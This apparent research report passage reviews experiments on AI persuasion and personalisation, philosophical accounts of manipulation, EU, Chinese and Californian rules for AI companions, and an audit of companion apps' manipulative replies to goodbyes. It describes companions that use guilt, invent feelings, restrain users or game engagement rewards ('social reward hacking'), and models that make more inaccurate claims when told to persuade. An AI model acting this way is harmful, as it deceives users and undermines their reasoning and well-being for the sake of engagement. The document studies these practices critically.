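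### Personal information in political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of personalisation. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Averaged across conditions, their opinions moved 9.4 points towards it compared with a control group.

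The researchers personalised the arguments in three ways. They told the model how strongly the person agreed at the start and why, in the person's own words. They trained models on earlier conversations and information such as the participants' age, gender and party. They also trained a second model on all this information to choose the most persuasive of several replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average effect, and no method added more than one point in any of the studies.

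The method of choosing between replies resembles the way the companion in the earlier example chose how to say goodnight. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. Without any personal data, this method added 2.3 points for two open models from Meta, but only about 0.6 for commercial models such as GPT-4.5.

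Predicting how people will respond therefore made some systems more persuasive, as the third premise suggests. But the predictor may mostly have learned what works on people in general. The replies it chose for the open models contained more factual claims, and adding the researchers' information about the individual improved the results very little.

### Information density

Facts mattered much more than personal details. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend heavily on understanding the listener did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences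 without judging them.

The researchers also counted the claims that a fact-checker could test, a measure they call information density. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The inaccuracy itself did not seem to persuade people, since a model told to use invented information became less accurate but no more persuasive.

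These counts show only a correlation, since nobody assigned the number of claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the cause. Newer models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points on the same kind of scale. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to an AI limited to a debater's message length and speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with debaters who had been coached on how the AI had beaten them.

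The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Other results suggest it was the number of claims. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell by 7. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Participants mostly failed to notice false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (r = 0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

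The human persuaders in these experiments said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. However, the persuaders chose their own strategies, and some may have turned to listening because the other person was hard to persuade.

### Why some studies find larger effects

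Other researchers have found that personalisation matters more. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent agreed with it more after the debate were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. Without that information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

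Both figures compare GPT-4 with human debaters. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of the information alone, an increase of about 50% in the odds (1.817 / 1.213 ≈ 1.5). With 150 debates per condition, this estimate is very imprecise, and even the 81.7% figure has a confidence interval from 26% to 161%.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages about consumer products, politics and health to match the reader's psychological profile, such as personality traits or political ideology. People found the matched messages more persuasive than messages that were not personalised, and were willing to pay or donate more.

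The difference in format probably explains much of the disagreement with Hackenburg and colleagues. Someone reading a single message cannot reply, so the message can only draw on what was already known about them. In a conversation, people soon say what they object to, and even a model without a profile can respond to that. The model in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison group therefore also had information about the listener, so their 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds to a conversation, rather than the total effect of knowing about the person.

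The studies also differed in the information they used to personalise messages and the outcomes they measured. Personality may be more useful for wording an advertisement than age or party is for arguing about housing policy. It is also easier to make a message seem more persuasive, or to raise what people say they would pay, than to change their opinion on a political issue. Personalisation also has less room to improve a message that already contains two dozen relevant facts than a short generic one.

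Little other research could settle the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers only one study that explicitly used personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reported two studies of written donation appeals. Appeals personalised to the reader's demographic group raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. A system that models a person wrongly can therefore be less persuasive than one that doesn't model them at all, which matters for a companion that guesses at its user's feelings.

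### Heart rate and pupil size

All of these studies used facts about people that change little during a conversation. Bariach's essay describes a hypothetical system that notices unspoken reactions and adjusts to them. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this in virtual reality. Its 24 participants each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two, the headset also sent the model measurements of how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

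Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Over all four conversations, they moved towards its position in 53% of those with sensing and 26% of those without. After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear sign that sensing had less effect on opinions. Disclosure always came in the second half, so the change in ratings may have other causes.

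These differences are large for such crude signals, and there is a simpler explanation than the model correctly inferring how people felt. Only the version with the measurements was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It asked fewer questions and made more direct assertions, and that style may have been more persuasive whatever the participants were feeling. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the model's inferences were right. Giving it another participant's measurements with the same instructions would show whether accuracy mattered.

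### Personal decisions and long acquaintance

Personal knowledge could matter more in a conversation with a companion than in a political chat with a stranger. Companions tend to write short messages, and when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short messages, it lost its advantage over coached debaters. Many of the questions people bring to a companion, such as whether to forgive a sister, also have few relevant facts to cite. To influence that decision, a companion would have to draw mostly on what the user had said about the sister.

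A companion would also know far more about its user than the models in these experiments knew about participants. The personal data Hackenburg and colleagues used consisted of a participant's opinion, the reason for it and nine facts about the person. A companion could learn from a year of evening conversations which arguments the user has given in to before, and at what time of night. It could then wait for a good moment to persuade them, which a model in a ten-minute study cannot do.

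*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to this situation. The researchers asked participants for a real decision in their lives and turned it into a statement such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." GPT-5 then argued against the participant's view. The 106 conversations of this kind shifted people's opinions significantly more than control conversations on unrelated topics did. Chatbots can therefore influence personal decisions as well as political opinions. But GPT-5 had no prior relationship with the participants, and the researchers did not compare versions given more or less information about the person.

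They also asked people their opinion after every AI message, mostly in conversations on general topics. About half barely changed their minds. The others changed their minds substantially early on, then partly returned to their original views. Average effects hide this split. A system that could predict who was likely to be persuaded could concentrate on those people without tailoring its arguments. Studies that randomly vary the personal information within a conversation do not measure this use of modelling, because the researchers decide whom the system talks to.

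The effects of a single conversation mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A companion could renew the effect by returning to the subject every day, but repetition could also irritate users or put them on guard. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which people discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks, should help to establish which outcome is more common. Its topics are climate change, maths anxiety and health misinformation, so it will be less informative about personal matters.

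The best evidence on advice from a familiar AI comes from Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received neither. People felt closer to the chatbot and became more receptive to its advice over that time, but they grew closer at the same rate whether or not it had the summaries or profile.

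After the first session, personalisation had made people in both personalised groups less receptive to the advice, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The group with summaries had no earlier conversations to summarise yet, so its chatbot differed from the non-personalised one only in having instructions to personalise. The attempt to seem personal may therefore have put people off, rather than any use of personal information. Receptiveness then rose in all three groups, and the group with questionnaire profiles partly caught up with the non-personalised group.

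At the end of the study, participants did a separate task in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object. Those whose chatbot had remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than the control group, but no more of the impossible ones. The result on plausible suggestions was exploratory and may not replicate.

Five days of assigned conversations are very different from a friendship someone has chosen and kept up for a year. Current evidence suggests that an AI can persuade people without knowing much about them, and that ordinary personal data makes it little more persuasive in a conversation. It is not yet known whether intimate knowledge adds more when a trusted companion has it.

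An experiment could test this by letting every companion remember its user in ordinary conversation, but allowing only half of them to use those memories when choosing how to argue for some harmless recommendation, such as an earlier bedtime. This would work better than switching off some companions' memories. Kirk and colleagues' participants clearly noticed whether the AI remembered them, and a companion that suddenly forgot its user would lose trust for that reason alone. The companies that run companion apps already have the long-standing users and conversation histories the experiment needs.

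## Where persuasion becomes manipulation, in philosophy and in law

The fourth premise of Bariach's argument is that a companion's persuasion may become manipulation. This report has so far defined manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason about the choice. That definition is enough for clear cases, such as a companion that lies to a lonely user about a friend, but it is less help with a companion that tells the truth at a carefully chosen moment, or that uses guilt to get someone to look after their health. Philosophers disagree about such cases, mainly over whether manipulation has to be hidden and whether anyone has to intend it. Lawmakers have mostly based their rules on harm, design goals or disclosure instead.

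### Persuasion, nudging, deception and coercion

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A patient needs a drug. A doctor who convinces him by explaining what it does uses rational persuasion, and one who forces him to take it uses coercion. A third doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He is intimidated and takes the drug to stay on good terms with her, though he isn't convinced he needs it. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation.

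*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion and deception as one kind of manipulation. The table applies these terms to a hypothetical companion that tries to get its user to renew a subscription.

| Kind of influence | How it works | What the companion might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives facts and reasons that the person can examine | Point out that the yearly plan would save £30 at the user's present rate of use |
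| Nudging | Changes how the options are presented | Show the yearly plan first |
| Manipulation | Gets round or weakens the person's reasoning | Ask how the user could leave after all they have been through together |
| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | Claim that the price doubles tomorrow |
| Coercion | Forcibly restricts the person's options | Threaten to send the user's messages to their employer |

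The border between nudging and manipulation is the hardest to draw. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Defenders of nudges point out that a surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into people, but who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors. The fact that he had to bump into some people does not excuse bumping his rival on purpose. Similarly, a companion has to reply in some tone and at some moment, but its maker still has to justify choosing the tone and timing for their effect on the user.

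### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their definition fits framing effects, misdirection and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). It fits nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips much less well, because the target usually notices them.

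*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father thinks New York is dangerous and keeps telling his daughter that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes there. She can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that this is not manipulation, because she knew what was influencing her. They say that she gave in to a bad reason if she could have resisted, and that her father coerced her if she could not.

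Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the definition implies that there was no manipulation, although the salesman would have done the same to a more trusting buyer. A regulator who accepted this definition might conclude that the remedy is to teach the public to spot tricks. That would be a poor remedy for companions, because a user can know that an app acts sad to keep them talking and still find it hard to log off.

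### Faulty mental states

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes three psychological "levers" that a manipulator can move, each with an ideal setting:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant.
- Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

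To manipulate someone is to try to move their thoughts or feelings away from what they ideally should be. Suppose Jill is worried about losing her job, and she and Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack mentions the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to argue. He has told her nothing false, but he has made an irrelevant fact seem important to the decision.

For Noggle, the ideal is whatever the influencer believes it to be, just as a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. So someone who vividly describes starving children, to make a listener as sad as the speaker thinks fitting, is not manipulating the listener, even though the appeal works through feeling. By the same rule, a sincere racist who stirs up fear is not manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this awkward consequence, but says the racist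 does wrong in a different way.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to define manipulation. Its weak point was pressure, since a teenager who nags for a phone may wear a parent down without changing what the parent believes or feels about phones. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle broadens the account to cover any influence that works by getting people to make a mistake. The parent's mistake is to give in against their better judgement. Critics doubt that all manipulative pressure works this way, since giving in to a friend who threatens to sulk for a week can be sensible.

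### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own definition has two conditions. A manipulator M acts manipulatively towards a person S if:

1. M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by a method m, and
2. M disregards whether m reveals to S any reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition concerns how M chose the method. A meditation app may send reminders because they show users why a pause would do them good. But the reminders are manipulative if the app's maker would have sent them anyway to increase use of the app, even if users have good reason to meditate, and whether or not they notice.

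This definition is broad enough to cover a lot of selling, as well as parents who use whatever works to get a small child into a coat. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. He also suggests that machines may be unable to influence people in any other way, since most AI systems cannot grasp causes, let alone reasons. That 2021 argument looks weaker now that language models routinely discuss reasons, though a system that can do so may still select its remarks for their effect.

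Other philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. Shlomo Cohen, for example, thinks cases of manipulation resemble one another in several ways, such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency, but that none of these features is essential.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. They define process harm as damage to a person's ability to reason and decide for themselves, and they count it as present in every manipulative attempt, even one that fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them.

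A companion that frightens a user into seeing a dentist does process harm but probably no outcome harm. Researchers can look for process harm in a companion's messages before anyone has used it, but to find outcome harm they have to follow what happens to people.

Philosophers mostly agree that a good outcome does not settle whether manipulation is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. Many people would think the friend was right, but that an honest way to help would have been better if there was one.

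### Four cases

The following invented cases separate the three accounts.

- **Timing:** Omar keeps his savings in an account that pays almost no interest. His companion has learned that he ignores advice at lunchtime and takes it late at night. It waits until 11 p.m. to tell him, truthfully, that another account would earn him £400 more a year.
- **Grief:** Ruth's husband has died. Her companion, which has no feelings, tells her that it misses him too and cried when it heard. She is comforted.
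- **Medicine:** Daniel has stopped taking his blood pressure tablets. His companion tells him that a stroke would break his daughter's heart, and that it will lie awake worrying about him. He takes a tablet.
- **Engagement:** A company trained its companion on a reward for longer conversations. As in the earlier goodnight example, the companion now brings up unfinished quarrels when users try to leave. Nobody at the company asked for this or knows about it.

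| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state (1996) | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Manipulation, if someone meant to conceal the timing | Manipulation only if the aim was to catch Omar when he judges badly | Manipulation, if the hour and the message were chosen only because they work |
| Grief | Manipulation, if Ruth believes in the feelings and someone meant her to | The same | Probably manipulation |
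| Medicine | Not manipulation, as far as Daniel sees what is going on | Depends on whether the guilt is meant to be fitting or excessive | Manipulation, if guilt would have been used whatever it revealed |
| Engagement | Not manipulation, because nobody meant to hide anything | Not manipulation, because nobody tried to lead users astray | Probably manipulation by the company |

In the timing case, a lot depends on why Omar is receptive at night. He may be calm and have time to read the terms, or he may be too tired to object to anything. Suppose he would accept good advice 20% of the time at lunch and 70% at night. If he would accept bad advice 5% of the time at lunch and 10% at night, the late hour mostly helps him respond to good reasons. If he would instead accept bad advice 60% of the time at night, the late hour has weakened his judgement, and he was lucky that the advice was good. The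 hidden-influence account treats both versions alike if the companion's maker conceals the timing. That seems to miss the more important difference, although Omar could reasonably resent the secrecy in either version.

If Ruth knows that her companion feels nothing and takes its words as she would a sad scene in a novel, the hidden-influence and faulty-state accounts give little reason to object. Klenk's account might still give one, because a sentence about imaginary tears gives her no reason to feel better, and the system may have produced it only because users rate such sentences highly. Cohen's work suggests a more relaxed view. People constantly smooth social life with small, harmless manipulations, and guests at a funeral often express more grief than they feel. But a company that charges Ruth by the month profits if she comes to depend on her companion, while a funeral guest does not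 usually profit if the widow comes to depend on the visit.

The companion's message reminds Daniel of his daughter's distress, which is real and relevant, so that part resembles the appeal about starving children. The companion's sleepless night is invented, and if Daniel believes in it, that part is deception on any of the accounts. His reason for stopping the tablets also matters. If he means to take them and keeps putting it off, guilt helps him do what he has already decided to do. If he stopped because they make him dizzy, guilt may lead him to ignore a problem that he ought to discuss with his doctor.

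### Whether manipulation needs intent

Only the carelessness account counts the engagement case as manipulation, and even that account requires the company to have had an aim. The company aimed to keep people talking and ignored how the system achieved this, which fits Klenk's two conditions fairly well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out several ways to treat an algorithm that tries many variations and keeps whatever increases a targeted behaviour:

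- Manipulation requires no intent, so the algorithm manipulates people.
- Manipulation requires intent, so it does not.
- It manipulates people in a looser sense, or has a "manipulation-like" influence.
- It manipulates people if it works without any concern for how its influence operates.
- It is manipulative because its designers took too little care to prevent this.

Human examples suggest that manipulation does not strictly require intent. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty and seem meant to, yet Joan does not consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it.

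Requiring intent has the advantage of separating manipulation from accident. If a companion's slow server kept users up late, nobody would call that manipulation. But in the engagement case, training kept the remark about the quarrel because it kept users from leaving, and would have dropped it otherwise. The remark exists because of its effect on users, as do the remarks a human manipulator chooses. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could reply that nobody has betrayed the user's trust, and that the company is guilty of negligence instead. That distinction matters for blame, but it makes very little difference to the user who loses an hour's sleep.

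Akbulut and colleagues include the word "deliberately" in their definition of manipulation, but they assess process harm by counting manipulative cues in a model's messages, which they can do without deciding what the model intends.

A company also can't easily remain ignorant of why its users stay. Once someone there finds out and leaves the system as it is, they have chosen the method for its effect. There is then little doubt that the company meets Klenk's definition, and if it doesn't disclose the finding, it comes close to meeting the hidden-influence account too.

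### When a companion changes the preferences that judge it

Each of the three accounts examines a single act of influence. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to a person over months. Alignment usually means making an AI system do what people want. Developers specify or demonstrate a goal, then use people's feedback to check whether the system meets it. This works best if what people want is stable and does not depend on the system. In a long relationship, what people want may depend heavily on the system, because their wishes and judgements shift under the influence of those they are close to.

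Socioaffective alignment is the attempt to align a system while taking this mutual influence into account. The corresponding failure is "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences or perceptions in ways that raise short-term scores but harm the user's long-term well-being. Those scores might be conversation length, the amount a user discloses, or the user's ratings. Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, as in the engagement case.

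In an invented example, Leila rates an evening with friends at 8 out of 10 and an evening with her AI companion at 5. One version of the companion encourages her to go out, so she has evenings she rates at 8. Another version praises her whenever she cancels. After six months her tastes have changed.

| Leila's rating | Evening with friends | Evening with the companion |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 5 |
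| After six months with the version that praises her for cancelling | 4 | 9 |

The evenings she spent at home are worth 9 by her new ratings but only 5 by her old ones. By the new ratings, the version that kept her at home beats the version that encouraged her to go out. A company that trains on current feedback would choose the version that changed her, and surveys of its users would support that choice.

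Always using the old ratings would not solve this. A companion that helped a shy person learn to enjoy parties would then score badly, because that person hated them at the start. Kirk and colleagues want systems to help users recognise patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse on reflection. That is more promising, but by the time Leila reflects, the companion has already influenced her thinking, and she may sincerely defend her evenings in.

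Accounts of manipulation can help here because they concern how a preference changed, not which preference is better. If Leila stayed in because the companion had helped her notice that her friends bored her, she changed her mind for a reason. If the companion flattered her each time she cancelled, and would have done so whatever her friends were like, the change counts as manipulation under Klenk's definition. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the companion did over the six months.

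Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas that such systems face, which they connect to the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness:

- whether to satisfy what a user wants now or to challenge them for the sake of later benefit
- how to keep a user's choices their own when the relationship is shaping them
- how to weigh good companionship from AI against the need for human company

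They do not claim to resolve these dilemmas, and say it is still hard in practice to tell legitimate changes of preference from undue influence. The medicine case is an example of the first dilemma, because a companion that never challenged Daniel would respect his present wishes but might let him have a stroke.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, and two of these bans are relevant to AI companions. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

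Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation in general. Several conditions have to hold together:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

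Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation, according to a summary by EPR, a European network of disability service providers. Grief and loneliness are not on the list, so a lawyer for Ruth could rely on her age if she is 85, but would have a harder case to make if she is 45. The condition of significant harm applies here as well.

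The law combines parts of the philosophical accounts. Subliminal techniques are the purest form of hidden influence, and deceptive ones produce faulty beliefs. The phrase "objective or effect" largely removes the need for intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody meant to manipulate, and lawmakers broadened its scope while drafting it. But the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. A company in the engagement case could argue that a technique nobody chose cannot be purposeful. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the article at length, but the law firm Wiggin points out that they are not binding, so the courts will decide what the article means.

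Most companions would escape the prohibition in Article 5 because of its significant harm condition. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that significant harm includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and that assessing it depends on context and severity. Akbulut and colleagues observe that this condition makes the law mainly a rule about outcomes. Article 5 does not prohibit process harm alone, however blatant the manipulation.

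### China's rules on human-like AI

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Final rules followed in 2026. The draft regulated the design of companions much more extensively than the EU's act does. It prohibited providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social contact, controlling their psychology or inducing dependence. It also prohibited emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health, and using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions.

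The draft required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Companionship services had to offer an easy way to exit and stop when a user asked to leave. The draft also barred providers from simulating the relatives of elderly users.

The draft also told providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction. A provider would need some kind of social world model to comply. The EU, by contrast, treats inferring emotions from faces or voices as high-risk. A companion that can detect dependence in order to reduce it can also use that ability to sell to dependent users, so the Chinese approach relies heavily on the ban on bad design goals and on the regulator's ability to discover those goals.

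### California's SB 243

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with human-like, adaptive responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, it may cover some general chatbots as well as apps like Replika. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service.

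The law relies mainly on disclosure and on preventing the worst outcomes. Operators must make clear that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. They must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

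SB 243 does not ban manipulation. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

### The four cases under the three laws

The table gives the likely results for the facts described. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection and medical devices, might still apply.

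| Case | EU, Article 5 | China, December 2025 draft | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Legal, since Omar benefits | Probably legal, since his decision is reasonable | Not covered |
| Grief | Legal unless it leads to significant harm | Legal unless it fosters dependence by design or damages her health | Legal if Ruth knows that the companion is not human |
| Medicine | Legal, since the tablets help Daniel | Probably legal | Not covered |
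| Engagement | Banned only if the harm is significant | Probably prohibited | Break reminders for known minors only |

Under the EU's act, small changes to the facts matter more than the companion's method. If Omar's companion had used the same late hour to sell him a ruinous loan, the harm would have been financial and possibly significant. If Daniel's doctor had told him to stop the tablets, the same guilty feelings could have led to physical harm. In both cases, the companion would have affected the user's reasoning in the same way as before.

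Ruth's case shows the limits of disclosure. Under SB 243, her companion can state clearly that it is an AI and tell her in the next sentence that it cried for her husband. The notice addresses the belief that she is talking to a person, but not the belief that her companion cares, which is the one that comforts her and may keep her paying.

The laws differ most on the engagement case. The rule on leaving in China's draft applies because a companion that answers "goodnight" with a question about a quarrel is arguably obstructing the user's exit. A regulator could show that from the conversation alone. Under the EU's act, a regulator would have to show that users suffered significant harm. One lost hour of sleep is unlikely to count, but hundreds might, especially if the user's health or job suffers.

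The regulator would also have to show that users took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. As with Jiang and Wang's forecasts of people's reactions, the best evidence would come from a randomised experiment, here one that withholds the question about the quarrel from half of users. Companies routinely run such experiments to test new features. To enforce Article 5 against a companion, a regulator will probably need access to those experiments or the power to order new ones.

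## Manipulation observed in companion apps and experiments

Outside researchers have already run a version of the experiment such a regulator would need. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) recorded how popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers then randomly assigned people to receive either a plain goodbye or one of the manipulative replies they had found, and measured how long each person stayed.

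### How six apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to an app before they leave, although they don't have to. De Freitas and colleagues searched conversations with three chatbots for 60 parting expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in very long conversations. A goodbye is therefore often a sign that one of the app's most engaged users is about to leave.

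For the audit, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps and classified them by hand. The paper calls the 1,200 exchanges "real farewells", although none involved a human user.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), gave none. The average is 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) without Flourish and 31% with it. Some reports give 43%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper. The current version still has "nearly half" in its closing discussion, but De Freitas (2026), in a webinar summary also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI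 Companions*, says "over one-third", which fits the 37.4% average.

The table shows the six tactics and how many of the 374 manipulative replies used each. Some replies used more than one. The last example is invented, and the others are from the apps.

| Tactic | Example | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 79 |
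| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 58 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm in the story and says "No, you're not going." | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Asks what the user is cooking this weekend | 12 |

The most common tactic, a reply such as "You're leaving already?", is also the mildest. A host might say the same thing out of politeness, and some definitions count it as manipulation only if someone chose it without caring whether it gave the user a reason to stay. The audit could not determine whether that was the case. But even without those 128 replies, 246 of the 1,000 replies used one of the other tactics.

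### Which replies kept people talking

In the main experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. They then picked a goodbye from a short list, and Jessie answered with a plain goodbye or with one of five tactics. The researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

Another 1,137 people read a similar exchange in an imaginary app. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The table combines average results from both experiments.

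| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

All five tactics kept people significantly longer than the plain goodbye did. The paper's widely quoted "up to 14×" refers to fear of missing out, which added 3.37 short messages and 82 seconds. That message count is more than 14 times the average after a plain goodbye. A company with millions of users would gain a lot from 82 seconds at every goodbye, though a single user might hardly notice them.

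Fear of missing out kept people talking mainly by making them curious. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. Everyone who had received the "one more thing" message showed curiosity, often by asking what it was. Messages that used restraint or emotional neglect provoked more protest, such as "Are you threatening me?" Angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, which suggests that they objected briefly and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the longer stays with any tactic, though people may feel little guilt about leaving a companion they had met only 15 minutes earlier.

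Many people also stayed to be polite. About 43% of those who wrote again answered courteously, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One person, whose arm Jessie had pretended to grab, offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the experiment establishes that these replies delay people. Its evidence on why is weaker, because the researchers only asked about feelings afterwards. The wording probably also explains part of the delay, since users have to answer to hear the "one more thing", whereas "Goodbye and take care" needs no reply. Adding a group that gets a harmless question, such as "Same time tomorrow?", would show how much of the effect comes from manipulation and how much from leaving the conversation open.

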